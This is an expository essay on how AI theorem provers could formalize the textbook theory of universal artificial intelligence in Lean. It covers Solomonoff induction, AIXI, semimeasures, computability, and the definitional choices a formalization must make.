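# Using AI theorem provers to formalize the textbook theory of universal artificial intelligence

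## The theory, its textbooks and what a proof assistant checks

Universal artificial intelligence (UAI) is a mathematical theory of ideal prediction and ideal action. It describes how well a predictor or an agent could do in an unknown environment, given unlimited computing power and assuming only that the environment follows some computable law. The ideal predictor, Solomonoff induction, goes back to work Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Marcus Hutter first described the ideal agent, AIXI, in 2000. Both are based on algorithmic information theory, the study of the shortest programs that can describe objects.

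A proof assistant is software for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. It checks each step of a proof mechanically. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called formalization, and usually autoformalization when an AI system does it. AI systems have begun to do this for whole textbooks. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe running one such system on 26 textbooks. Whether such systems could do the same for the textbooks of UAI depends on what those books contain and exactly what a proof assistant checks.

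### The books

The founding text is Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), 278 pages in eight chapters. It combines sequential decision theory, which suits an agent acting in a known environment, with algorithmic information theory, which suits a passive predictor in an unknown one. The chapters move from complexity and universal prediction to agents in known environments, then to AIXI, and finally to special classes of environment and computable versions of the agent. Most chapters end with open problems, and Hutter offers small cash prizes for some of them. He explains on the book's web page that some of these problems require a proof, while others require the reader to make a verbal description or idea rigorous, so some of the book is not yet precise enough to formalize.

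*An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) covers the same theory in 516 pages and sixteen chapters. Hutter and colleagues call the book a prequel and a sequel, not a second edition. It is a prequel because a long background chapter covers the probability, information theory and computability theory that a late undergraduate may lack, and a sequel because it adds twenty years of results. The additions include context tree weighting (an efficient way to average over a very large family of simple predictors), settings with several agents, and practical approximations of AIXI. The last two chapters cover safety and philosophy.

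The standard reference for the foundations is *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, which has grown from 546 pages in 1993 to 834 in its fourth edition (2019). Its eight chapters cover complexity, algorithmic probability, inductive reasoning, and applications in combinatorics, computational complexity and physics. Writers on UAI borrow their basic objects from it. For example, *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites its fourth chapter for the machine that defines Solomonoff's predictor. The three books total a little over 1,600 pages, with a good deal of overlap.

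### Programs and complexity

A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory. Number all such machines, and write $\varphi_i(x)$ for the output of machine $i$ on input $x$. A universal machine $U$ takes both the number and the input, and imitates the machine with that number:

$$U(i, x) = \varphi_i(x)$$

If machine 7 doubles its input, then $U(7, 5) = 10$. There are infinitely many universal machines, and the theory fixes one in advance, called the reference machine. Everything below depends on that choice to some degree.

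The programs for $U$ are strings of bits, and the theory usually requires them to be self-delimiting: no program may be the beginning of another, so that the machine can tell from the bits alone where a program ends. The set {0, 10, 11} qualifies. The set {0, 01} does not, since a machine that has read a 0 cannot tell whether to start work or wait for another bit. With $|p|$ for the length of program $p$ in bits, every self-delimiting set satisfies Kraft's inequality:

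$$\sum_p 2^{-|p|} \le 1$$

For {0, 10, 11} the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4, which is exactly 1.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that makes the reference machine output $x$:

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits because, as *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) puts it, random strings are their own shortest description. The complexity $K(\nu)$ of a hypothesis $\nu$ about the world is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives each hypothesis the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. By Kraft's inequality, these weights sum to at most one, so they can serve as prior probabilities that favour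 simple hypotheses and exclude none.

A different reference machine changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, a critical review of the theory, points out that once a string is fixed, two machines can be chosen whose values of $K$ for it differ by an arbitrarily large amount.

### Ideal prediction

The prediction problem is to guess the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols so far. An ordinary probability distribution over infinite binary sequences assigns to each finite string $x$ the probability that the sequence starts with $x$, and the probabilities of $x0$ and $x1$ add up to that of $x$. A semimeasure $\nu$ relaxes this. The extensions of a string may weigh less in total than the string itself:

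$$\nu(\epsilon) \le 1, \qquad \nu(x0) + \nu(x1) \le \nu(x)$$

Suppose $\nu(\epsilon) = 1$, $\nu(0) = 1/2$ and $\nu(1) = 1/4$, where $\epsilon$ is the empty string. One natural reading is that the missing quarter is the probability that no symbol ever arrives.

The theory needs semimeasures because programs can fall silent. Solomonoff's universal prior $M$ comes from a monotone machine, which reads a stream of bits, writes a stream of symbols and never takes back a symbol. Feed a universal machine of this kind with coin flips; $M(x)$ is the probability that its output begins with $x$. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, gives the formula

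$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$, and the sum runs over minimal programs, meaning the bits that the machine has read at the moment it writes the last symbol of $x$.

A toy machine, though far from universal, illustrates the formula. On input 0 it prints zeros forever, on input 10 it prints a single 0 and then nothing, and on input 11 it prints ones forever. The output begins with 0 for programs 0 and 10, so $M(0) = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4$. It begins with 00 only for program 0, so $M(00) = 1/2$, and it never begins with 01, so $M(01) = 0$. The sum $M(00) + M(01)$ is 1/4 less than $M(0)$ because program 10 prints nothing after its first 0. After one 0, the predicted probability of a second is $M(00)/M(0) = 2/3$.

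There is another road to much the same predictor. A Bayes mixture is a weighted sum over a countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate distributions:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, \nu(x), \qquad w_\nu > 0, \quad \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu \le 1$$

Suppose the two candidates are a fair coin and a coin that always lands heads, each with weight 1/2. The mixture gives three heads in a row probability 1/2 · 1/8 + 1/2 · 1 = 9/16, and four heads 17/32. After three heads, it therefore predicts a fourth with probability 17/18, and computing this doesn't require knowing which coin is being tossed.

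Solomonoff induction amounts to this procedure with the much larger class of all lower semicomputable semimeasures. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can print better and better lower bounds that converge to its value, even if no program can bound the remaining error. With weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$, the mixture agrees with $M$ up to a constant factor, but *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) shows that the exact relation between the definitions in use needs careful statement.

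A mixture predicts well because it has a property called dominance, meaning that $\xi(x) \ge w_\nu\, \nu(x)$ for every candidate $\nu$ and every string $x$. This follows from dropping all the other terms from the sum, since none of them is negative. Solomonoff's central theorem follows from dominance. If the data come from a computable distribution $\mu$ over binary sequences, then the squared differences between $M$'s predictions and the true probabilities, added up over all time, have an expected total of at most $\tfrac{1}{2} \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant. For a distribution that takes 100 bits to write down, that is about 35 plus the constant. Because the total is finite, the expected squared error must tend to zero.

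### Ideal action

AIXI extends prediction to an agent that acts. In each cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. The agent's life ends after cycle $m$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of the action rule in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} (r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-|q|}$$

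The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each program $q$ is a possible environment, and the last sum adds the weights of all programs that would respond to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ with exactly these observations and rewards, so a program that contradicts the history so far contributes nothing. The bracketed term is the reward still to come. For each remaining cycle in order, the maximum selects the best action and the sum averages over what the environment may send.

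Suppose that only one cycle is left and that two programs fit the history, one of 3 bits with weight 1/8 and one of 5 bits with weight 1/32. Under the shorter program, going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns 0. Under the longer one, going left earns 0 and going right earns 3. The weighted reward is 4/32 for left and 3/32 for right, so AIXI goes left. If the reward of 3 were 5 instead, right would score 5/32 and AIXI would go right, because the larger reward would outweigh the longer program's lower probability.

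### Proving theorems about what no program can compute

No program computes $K$. If one did, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But the second program would be only a few thousand bits long, so the string it prints would have a complexity of at most a few thousand bits, a contradiction.

Sterkenburg adapts an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that $M$ is not computable. Given any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence on which that predictor never converges, by always appending a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. Since $M$ converges on every computable sequence, it cannot be a computable predictor.

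Computing AIXI raises the same problem and adds others. Hutter's 2012 survey describes AIXI with a finite lifetime as limit-computable, meaning that a program could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but could never confirm that it had settled. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI with an infinite horizon, and with value defined as in the 2005 book, is not limit-computable for at least some reference machines. This is partly because it is hard to determine whether two actions tie for best, and partly because the book's definition of value conditions on surviving forever. An agent that accepts a nearly best action, under a different definition of value, is limit-computable.

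None of this prevents anyone from proving theorems about these objects. A definition has to pick out an object; it need not supply a method for calculating it. Sterkenburg's proof that a mixture predictor is optimal is a good example. Charge a predictor the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each symbol that actually came. On a string $x$ the mixture then pays $-\log \xi(x)$ in total and a rival $\nu$ pays $-\log \nu(x)$. By dominance,

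$$-\log \xi(x) + \log \nu(x) \;\le\; -\log\big(w_\nu\, \nu(x)\big) + \log \nu(x) \;=\; -\log w_\nu$$

so the mixture never falls behind by more than a constant, on any string. When the class contains every computable distribution, nobody can run the mixture. The inequality holds all the same.

Proof assistants can accommodate this. In Lean, a widely used one, an author can mark a definition as "noncomputable" and still prove things about it. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual defines a function that the compiler cannot turn into a running program, and uses it in a proof.

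### How a proof assistant works

Here is a complete Lean theorem, adapted from an example in Rammal and colleagues:

```lean
theorem small_sum (n : Nat) (hn : n < 6) :
    n + 4 < 10 := by
  exact Nat.add_lt_add_right hn 4
```

The first line names the theorem and lists its assumptions: `n` is a natural number, and `n` is less than 6 (an assumption named `hn`). The second line, up to the sign `:=`, gives the conclusion and completes the statement. The word `by` opens the proof, which is on the third line. It uses `Nat.add_lt_add_right`, an existing theorem that adding the same number on the right of both sides preserves an inequality. Applied to `hn` and 4, this theorem gives `n + 4 < 6 + 4`, and Lean computes that 6 + 4 is 10. A definition looks similar, but it introduces a new object, such as a function or the notion of a semimeasure, that later statements can refer to.

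Lean's kernel checks whether the proof is correct. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as a program with only the machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. Its small size matters because it is the only part that has to be reliable. A search procedure or a language model can produce the proof by any means, and the kernel still checks the result. Users don't have to rely on a single kernel, either. The Lean kernel arena's page for Mathlib lists several independently written checkers that accept an export of the whole library, which is 112 million lines in machine form. The fastest takes about a minute.

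Mathlib is the shared library that Lean users build on, and all such work starts from existing results, as the example does. Rammal and colleagues put Mathlib at roughly 2.1 million lines of code. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated. Coverage is uneven, and where a textbook uses a notion that Mathlib lacks, someone has to define it and prove its basic properties before the book's first theorem can be stated.

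An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. One makes equivalent propositions equal, one permits choosing an element from anything non-empty, and one makes related objects equal in a quotient. Users can add their own axioms, but a false axiom can let Lean accept proofs of false statements. An example in the Lean manual adds a false axiom and uses it to prove 2 = 5 in one line.

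The placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. With `sorry` in the third line above, the file still compiles, but with a warning. Authors use it to sketch a development before filling in the proofs. Internally, it is an axiom that proves any statement. A theorem with a complete proof of its own may still depend on a lemma whose proof is `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals this dependence by listing every axiom the theorem uses, directly or through other theorems.

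### Three jobs, of which the kernel checks one

To formalize a textbook, an AI system has to choose definitions, write statements and find proofs. The kernel checks the proofs. It also rejects malformed definitions and statements, such as an inequality between a string and a number, but it cannot compare the formal text with the textbook. A theorem's name doesn't guarantee what the theorem states, either. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, even if it isn't the Riemann hypothesis.

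Lean's reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. It also advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and the tool rebuilds the submitted proof in isolation and checks that it proves exactly that statement. Comparator cannot detect a mistake in the trusted statement itself.

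A small change in wording can make a formal theorem trivial, as the dominance of $M$ shows. The textbook theorem is that for every lower semicomputable semimeasure $\nu$ there is a constant $c > 0$ such that, for every string $x$, $M(x) \ge c\,\nu(x)$. To formalize it, a system must define monotone machines, minimal programs and lower semicomputability, then state the theorem and prove it. If the system puts "there is a constant" after "for every string", the statement looks almost the same but becomes trivial, because $c$ can now depend on $x$. Since $M(x)$ is always positive and $\nu(x)$ is never more than 1, $c = M(x)$ works. The kernel would accept a proof of either statement, but Solomonoff's convergence theorem follows only from the first, because its proof needs one constant that works for strings of every length.

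## What must be defined before the theorems can be stated

Almost every concept in the theorems about $M$ and AIXI, from universal machines to optimal actions, has more than one definition in the literature. The definitions are often interchangeable, but sometimes the choice between them determines which theorems are true.

### Machines, and what makes one universal

A plain machine, which puts no restriction on its programs, is the simplest to formalize, but it cannot supply prior weights because their total would be infinite. Write $C(n)$ for the length of the shortest plain program that outputs the number $n$. The binary digits of $n$ describe it, so $C(n) \le \log_2 n + c$ for some constant $c$, and therefore $2^{-C(n)} \ge 2^{-c}/n$. The sum of $1/n$ over all $n$ is infinite, so the sum of these weights is too. For self-delimiting programs, Kraft's inequality keeps the total finite,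 so $K$ uses a prefix machine, one whose halting programs form a self-delimiting set.

A prefix machine can't replace the monotone machine. $M(x)$ is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$, but Hutter warns that the two do not always predict equally well. The convergence proof uses the semimeasure inequality and an exact chain rule for conditional probabilities, and $2^{-K(x)}$ satisfies neither. A formalization therefore needs both kinds of machine. It must also distinguish $K$ from monotone complexity $Km$, the length of the shortest program that prints a given infinite sequence without ever halting, because $Km$ appears in the error bound for deterministic sequences.

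In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter describe a monotone machine as having a read-only input tape and a write-only output tape that each move one way, a work tape that moves both ways, and a finite set of internal states. Formalizing this definition directly would require reasoning about tape heads in every later construction. A simpler option is to use a computable function $f(p, t)$ that gives the output after $t$ steps on input $p$, where more input or more time can only extend the output. Any such $f$ gives the same $M$ as a tape machine that reads one more bit at each step and prints whatever $f$ adds, because both produce the same output from an infinite stream of coin flips. But that machine may read bits it does not need, which makes individual programs longer, so $Km$ can change even though $M$ does not.

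"Universal" is harder. Most authors, as Wood and colleagues observe, build one particular reference machine and leave the general notion at something like "a machine that can emulate any other". Their own definition takes a list $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ of all monotone machines and a self-delimiting codeword $I(i)$ for each number $i$, and requires

$$U(I(i)\,p) = T_i(p)$$

so that $U$ reads the codeword and then behaves like $T_i$. The standard name for this is universality by adjunction. The definition also requires that the programs on which $U$ produces output coincide with the strings of the form $I(i)\,p$. Taken literally, no machine meets that condition. Some $T_i$ never prints anything, and for that $i$ the programs $I(i)\,p$ produce no output. The intended condition is surely that every program which does produce output has this form, and a human reader makes the correction without noticing.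 A system that copied the sentence into Lean could go on to prove anything it liked about universal machines, since there would be none.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) drops the extra condition and distinguishes universality by adjunction from two weaker properties also called "universal". A machine is surjective if every finite string is the output of some input. It is optimal if its semimeasure dominates that of every other monotone machine. The machine that copies its input to its output is surjective, but it gives a run of $n$ zeros probability $2^{-n}$, while a machine that prints zeros forever gives the same run probability 1. The ratio between these probabilities, $2^n$, exceeds any constant for large enough $n$, so the copying machine is not optimal. Every machine that is universal by adjunction is optimal, and every optimal machine is surjective, but neither converse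 holds.

A simple safeguard against empty or trivial definitions is to prove that some objects satisfy the definition and others do not. *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (2026) does this in Lean, using one definition of universality to prove that certain small machines are universal and that others cannot be. A formal proof that a universal monotone machine exists would expose the silent-machine problem in the same way. The paper's formal model also reproduces the step counts of all the published test runs except one, which was published as 1,073 steps but recomputed as 1,173.

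### Coin flips or a weighted sum

The formula for $M$ sums over minimal programs. Young avoids them by writing $M(x)$ as the probability of a set of infinite coin-flip sequences, which suits a library with a developed theory of measures.

The mixture should be defined as a sum over natural numbers. To show that the mixture is lower semicomputable, Hutter replaces the set of semimeasures with a numbered list $\nu_1, \nu_2, \ldots$ that may repeat the same semimeasure, and gives position $i$ the weight $2^{-K(i)}$. A program must also be able to generate the list. The word "enumeration" usually implies this, but in Lean it could easily be formalized as an arbitrary function from the natural numbers to semimeasures. The theorem that a universal mixture is lower semicomputable would then be false, because there are uncountably many ways to order the list but only countably many programs, so most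 orderings produce a mixture that no program can approximate from below.

$M$ and the mixture $\xi$ were already known to agree up to a constant factor. Wood and colleagues showed that the agreement can be made exact. For every machine that is universal by adjunction, $M$ equals some universal mixture on all non-empty strings, and every universal mixture equals the $M$ of some such machine.

To get from a machine to a mixture, split each productive program into its codeword and the rest. With $\lambda_i(x)$ for the probability that $T_i$, fed coin flips, prints something beginning with $x$, this gives

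$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-|I(i)|}\, \lambda_i(x)$$

The weights add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, and every lower semicomputable semimeasure appears among the $\lambda_i$, apart from its value on the empty string. To get from the weights back to a machine, we write each weight as a sum of powers of one half, so that 3/8 becomes 1/4 + 1/8. We then find a codeword of matching length for each piece, here 2 bits and 3 bits, and build a machine that runs $T_i$ after reading any codeword assigned to $i$.

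$M$ and $\xi$ are not equal on the empty string. Every output begins with the empty string, so $M(\epsilon) = 1$. A universal mixture includes semimeasures with $\nu(\epsilon) < 1$, so $\xi(\epsilon)$ is always less than 1. The formal theorem therefore has to exclude the empty string explicitly instead of stating that $M$ and $\xi$ are equal as functions.

Some texts define a universal prior by dominance alone, as any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others. This class is strictly larger than the class of universal mixtures. For $M$, the fraction of probability lost after a string $x$ of length $n$ is at least $c\,2^{-K(n)}$ for some constant $c > 0$, because $U$ can run a program that simulates another program but stops after $n$ bits. Take any dominant semimeasure $\delta$ and define $\delta'(\epsilon) = 1$, $\delta'(0) = \delta'(1) = 1/2$, and $\delta'(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\delta(x)$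 for longer strings. Then $\delta'$ still dominates everything, with constants half as large, but it loses no probability at the first symbol, so it cannot be a universal mixture. In Young's terms, $\delta'$ belongs to a machine that is optimal but not universal by adjunction, because a machine that always prints a first bit cannot simulate one that prints nothing.

The choice of definition depends on the theorem. Solomonoff's convergence theorem needs only dominance, so a formalizer could prove it for every dominant semimeasure and postpone defining machines until they need to prove that such a semimeasure exists. The lower bound on lost probability needs the narrower class.

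Young's main addition is a predictor that can learn from a collection of separate sequences. It takes a weighted sum of Solomonoff priors and adjusts the weights as it sees each sequence. Young proves that these sums, too, are exactly the universal mixtures. Any list of lower semicomputable semimeasures gives the same class if a program can generate the list and it includes every universal mixture, whatever else is on it. A formalizer therefore doesn't have to single out the universal machines, which no program can do. Young also shows that dropping the troublesome condition about output leaves the class of priors unchanged, so the equation $U(I(i)\,p) = T_i(p)$ is enough. An AI assistant supplied an early proof about mixtures of universal machines, which Young then generalized.

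### Real numbers in a library about natural numbers

*Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions* (Carneiro, 2018) describes the development of Mathlib's computability theory. Its basic objects are partial recursive functions, which take natural numbers to natural numbers and may be undefined on some inputs. Mathlib's *The primitive recursive functions* extends the framework to any type whose elements have a suitable code as natural numbers. Finite strings have such codes, but the values of a semimeasure are real numbers, which cannot all be coded this way because there are uncountably many of them.

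Hutter gets round this by approximation, calling $f$ lower semicomputable if some computable function $\phi(x, t)$ with rational values never decreases as $t$ grows and converges to $f(x)$. Leike and Hutter use comparison instead, requiring that a program can list all pairs of a string $x$ and a rational $q$ with $f(x) > q$. The two definitions agree here because a program can turn the approximations into a list by listing the rationals below each one, and can recover approximations from a list by taking the largest rational listed so far for $x$.

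They come apart over the word "computable". Hutter's paper on priors has the term "estimable" for a function that a program can approximate to any precision requested. Leike and Hutter call a function computable if a program can decide, for every $x$ and $q$, whether $f(x) > q$. Consider

$$a(n) = \begin{cases} 2^{-t} & \text{if program } n \text{ halts at step } t \\ 0 & \text{if it never halts} \end{cases}$$

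Running program $n$ for $k$ steps gives $a(n)$ to within $2^{-k}$, so $a$ is estimable. But $a$ is not computable in Leike and Hutter's sense, because $a(n) > 0$ exactly when program $n$ halts, and no program can decide that for every $n$.

Leike and Hutter's paper contains a lemma that sums, differences and products of computable functions are computable. The lemma is false under their definition, which tests computability by comparison with rationals, so Lean's kernel would reject any proof of it. Both $\sqrt{2} + a(n)$ and the constant $\sqrt{2}$ are computable by comparison, because neither takes a rational value and good enough approximations therefore settle every comparison with a rational. Their difference is $a(n)$, which is not computable by comparison. With the approximation-based definition, the lemma is true and the paper's upper bounds for AIXI can still be proved. A human formalizer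 would probably just change the definition, but an AI system instructed to stay close to the text would have to recognize that the text needs changing.

### Semimeasures in a library built for measures

For the dominance and convergence theorems, a semimeasure can be defined as a function on finite strings that satisfies the two inequalities. This definition is not enough for theorems that involve a set of infinite sequences or the expected value of a quantity that depends on the whole future. Mathlib's integrals require a measure, which must be additive, meaning that the values of disjoint sets add up to the value of their union. A semimeasure need not be additive.

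Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the literature generally stops at the values on strings. They knew of no published theory of semimeasures on infinite sequences beyond suggestions in the 2024 textbook. Following one of these, they add every finite sequence as a possible outcome, with the meaning "the sequence stops here", and give it the missing probability:

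$$P(\text{stops at } x) = \nu(x) - \nu(x0) - \nu(x1)$$

They prove that if $\nu(\epsilon) = 1$, there is exactly one probability measure $P$ on the set of finite and infinite sequences for which $\nu(x)$ is the probability that the outcome begins with $x$. This restores additivity. For the toy machine of the previous section, $P$ assigns 1/2 to zeros forever, 1/4 to ones forever, and 1/4 to a single 0 and then nothing. These add up to 1, and the 1/4 that was missing after the first 0 is now the probability of stopping there.

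A formalizer could instead keep only the infinite sequences and extend $\nu$ to sets of them, accepting that the result is not additive. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, there is a probability of 1/2 that no symbol ever arrives, and otherwise a fair coin generates the sequence. The set of all infinite sequences has value 1, because the probability that no symbol arrives is counted towards it. Removing any single sequence lowers the value to 1/2. Many ordinary lemmas about measures fail for such an object, including the one that the values of a growing family of sets converge to the value of their union.

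Working only with measures would be simpler, but each way of eliminating semimeasures has a drawback. No algorithm can decide which programs compute probability measures, so we cannot filter the others out of the mixture. Rescaling the predictions so that they add up to 1 turns $M$ into a measure, but the result is no longer lower semicomputable. Counting only the programs that print infinitely many symbols also gives a measure, up to a constant factor, but Leike and Hutter list it as not even limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter's construction leaves $M$ unchanged on strings and adds $P$ for the theorems that need an integral.

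### Environments, reward and time

The general theory represents an environment as a family of semimeasures, one for each sequence of actions. The notation $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ means the probability of the percepts $e_1 \ldots e_t$ (each an observation with its reward) if the agent takes the actions $a_1 \ldots a_t$. Leike and Hutter start from an infinite sequence of actions and add the condition that later actions cannot affect earlier percepts. Wyeth and Hutter define $\nu$ on finite histories, so the condition holds automatically. Their definition is also easier to write in Lean.

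An environment assigns no probabilities to the agent's actions, so the double bar does not denote conditional probability, which would require a joint distribution over actions and percepts. A system that used Mathlib's conditional probability here would have to invent that distribution and would end up with a different theory. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) deliberately develop such a theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents predict actions and percepts jointly, so an agent's own choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

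A discount function gives the reward in cycle $t$ a weight $\gamma_t \ge 0$, usually smaller for later cycles, and the weights have a finite sum. A fixed lifetime $m$ is the special case in which $\gamma_t$ is 1 up to cycle $m$ and 0 afterwards, so one formal definition covers both. For any single $m$, only finitely many policies differ within the lifetime, and a program can store the best one as a table, so "AIXI with lifetime $m$ is computable" is trivially true. For finite lifetimes, computability is a nontrivial question only if the program receives $m$ as an input.

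Without discounting, there may be no best policy. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the agent receives a single reward of $1 - 1/t$, where $t$ is the first cycle in which it presses a button. It should press eventually, but waiting one more cycle always earns a larger reward. An "arg max" over policies would then be undefined.

The choice with the largest consequences is the definition of value. Hutter's 2005 book defines the infinite-horizon value iteratively, as a limit over longer and longer lifetimes. At the start of the agent's life, and up to a constant factor, it is

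$$V = \lim_{m \to \infty} \sum_{e_{1:m}} \nu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})\,(\gamma_1 r_1 + \cdots + \gamma_m r_m)$$

The recursive definition adds the expected reward of the current cycle to the value of what follows. Written out in full, it becomes

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \sum_{e_{1:k}} \nu(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k})\,\gamma_k r_k$$

$W$ weights each reward by the probability of the history up to that reward's cycle, while $V$ uses the probability of the whole history up to $m$, as $m$ goes to infinity. If the environment might stop, a reward collected before the end counts in $W$ but not in $V$.

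Leike and Hutter show the difference with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second gives a small reward, such as 0.01, and then the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent that maximizes $W$ takes the first action, while an agent that maximizes $V$ takes the second, because $V$ assigns 0 to an action after which no history continues forever. $V$ and $W$ are equal in an environment that never ends, but AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure, so the distinction always matters for AIXI.

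The two values are easy to confuse because the notation differs between texts. In the 2015 paper, $V$ is the iterative value and $W$ is the recursive one. In Leike's 2016 thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, $W$ is the value that conditions on surviving forever. A system that matched symbols across the two texts would swap the definitions.

The two definitions also put AIXI at different levels of uncomputability. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether any given program halts. The limit-computable functions are exactly those a program can compute with the help of one. A second-level oracle answers the same question about programs that use the first, and so on. Leike and Hutter prove that oracles of the following levels are sufficient to compute AIXI's policy:

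| Definition of value | Exactly optimal policy | Nearly optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative, infinite horizon | 3 | 2 |
| Recursive, infinite horizon | 2 | 1 |
| Either, finite lifetime | 2 | 1 |

They also prove that, for some reference machines, no nearly optimal policy under the iterative definition is limit-computable, so the 2 in the first row cannot in general be improved to a 1. The reason is that when rewards are non-negative, the partial sums of $W$ can only grow, which lets a program approximate them from below, whereas those of $V$ can fall as the probability of surviving to cycle $m$ shrinks.

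The assumption that rewards are non-negative is therefore substantive, and it also affects the agent's behaviour. Suppose, as in another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, that action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the environment before the reward arrives. With discount weights $2^{-t}$, always taking action 1 has a recursive value of 1 and always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3. If we subtract 3 from every reward, the values become −2 and −1/3, and the ranking reverses because an early end now avoids negative rewards. In an environment that cannot end, subtracting a constant from every reward never changes a ranking.

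The discussion so far treats missing probability as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter consider it just as natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next, and to value a policy by the worst continuation consistent with $\nu$. In the original example, the worst continuation still gives reward 1 per cycle, which raises the value of always taking action 2 to 4/3, above the value of action 1. If the smallest possible reward is 0, this worst-case value equals the recursive value. A faithful formalization of the 2005 book would need $V$, while one of the agent its readers usually have in mind would need $W$. It would be sensible to define both and prove when they agree.

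### Equally good actions

Under the textbook definition, an optimal policy takes "the" action with the highest value. Leike and Hutter remark that it does not matter how the agent breaks ties between actions, which is true of the value the agent obtains but not of whether its policy is computable. In an environment where the reward is always 1, every policy is optimal, including an uncomputable one whose action in cycle $t$ reveals whether program $t$ halts.

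A formalizer can define an optimal policy in at least three ways. The definition can make optimality a property that many policies share, in which case the computability theorems are claims that some optimal policy has a given level. It can instead fix an order on the actions and take the first of the best, as Leike and Hutter do in their proofs. It can also let Lean's axiom of choice pick an action, which is the quickest option to write but the least useful, since nobody could then prove anything about how hard the resulting policy is to compute.

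Ties also explain why exact optimality requires one more oracle in the table above. If two actions have different values, increasingly accurate approximations eventually show which is higher, but if the values are equal, the approximations never rule out a small difference. Hutter's 2012 survey set this difficulty aside when it described finite-lifetime AIXI as limit-computable; the later paper proves limit-computability only for nearly optimal policies.

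"Nearly optimal" needs a careful definition. Leike and Hutter apply it to a whole policy, whose value from every history must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Their proof constructs a policy that picks a nearly best action in each cycle, and the small losses can add up. Suppose the discount weights shrink by a factor of 0.9 per cycle and are scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1. An agent that accepts a reward of 0.9 instead of 1 in the first cycle and then acts optimally loses only 0.01, but one that accepts 0.9 in every cycle loses 0.1. The theorem still holds if the tolerance shrinks quickly enough from one cycle to the next, but a formal proof would have to include that step.

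### What Mathlib and CSLib supply

Mathlib's computability theory includes more than basic definitions. Mathlib's *Gödel Numbering for Partial Recursive Functions* defines codes for programs and an evaluator that can run any of them, and proves Kleene's recursion theorem. It also defines a version of the evaluator whose search is bounded by $k$. Raising $k$ never loses a result, and every result appears for some $k$. Approximation from below requires this pattern, and a formalizer could use it for lower semicomputable functions and for machines of the form $f(p, t)$. Mathlib's *Computability theory and the halting problem* proves that the halting problem is undecidable.

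Self-delimiting programs have less support. In January 2026, Gershuni offered Mathlib a package that proves Kraft's inequality for finite and infinite codes, and its converse, that suitable lengths always have a self-delimiting code (*Kraft's Inequality and Converse*, 2026). Gershuni wrote it with extensive help from AI assistants. The first part to go forward, *Kraft-McMillan Inequality*, covers finite sets of codewords and builds on the definition in *Uniquely Decodable Codes*. The set of all programs is infinite, but the extension is short, because a sum of positive terms is at most 1 if every finite part of it is. The converse takes more work, because the code must be computable as well as exist. To turn a mixture into a machine, a program has to assign codewords as the lengths arrive, without seeing later ones. In February, a participant in the same discussion was not sure that Mathlib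 defined prefix codes yet.

CSLib is a newer Lean library that is meant to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to include many models of computation, among them Turing machines with limits on time or memory. For UAI, this would help most with defining the machines.

| Choice | Available or planned | Left for a UAI project |
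|---|---|---|
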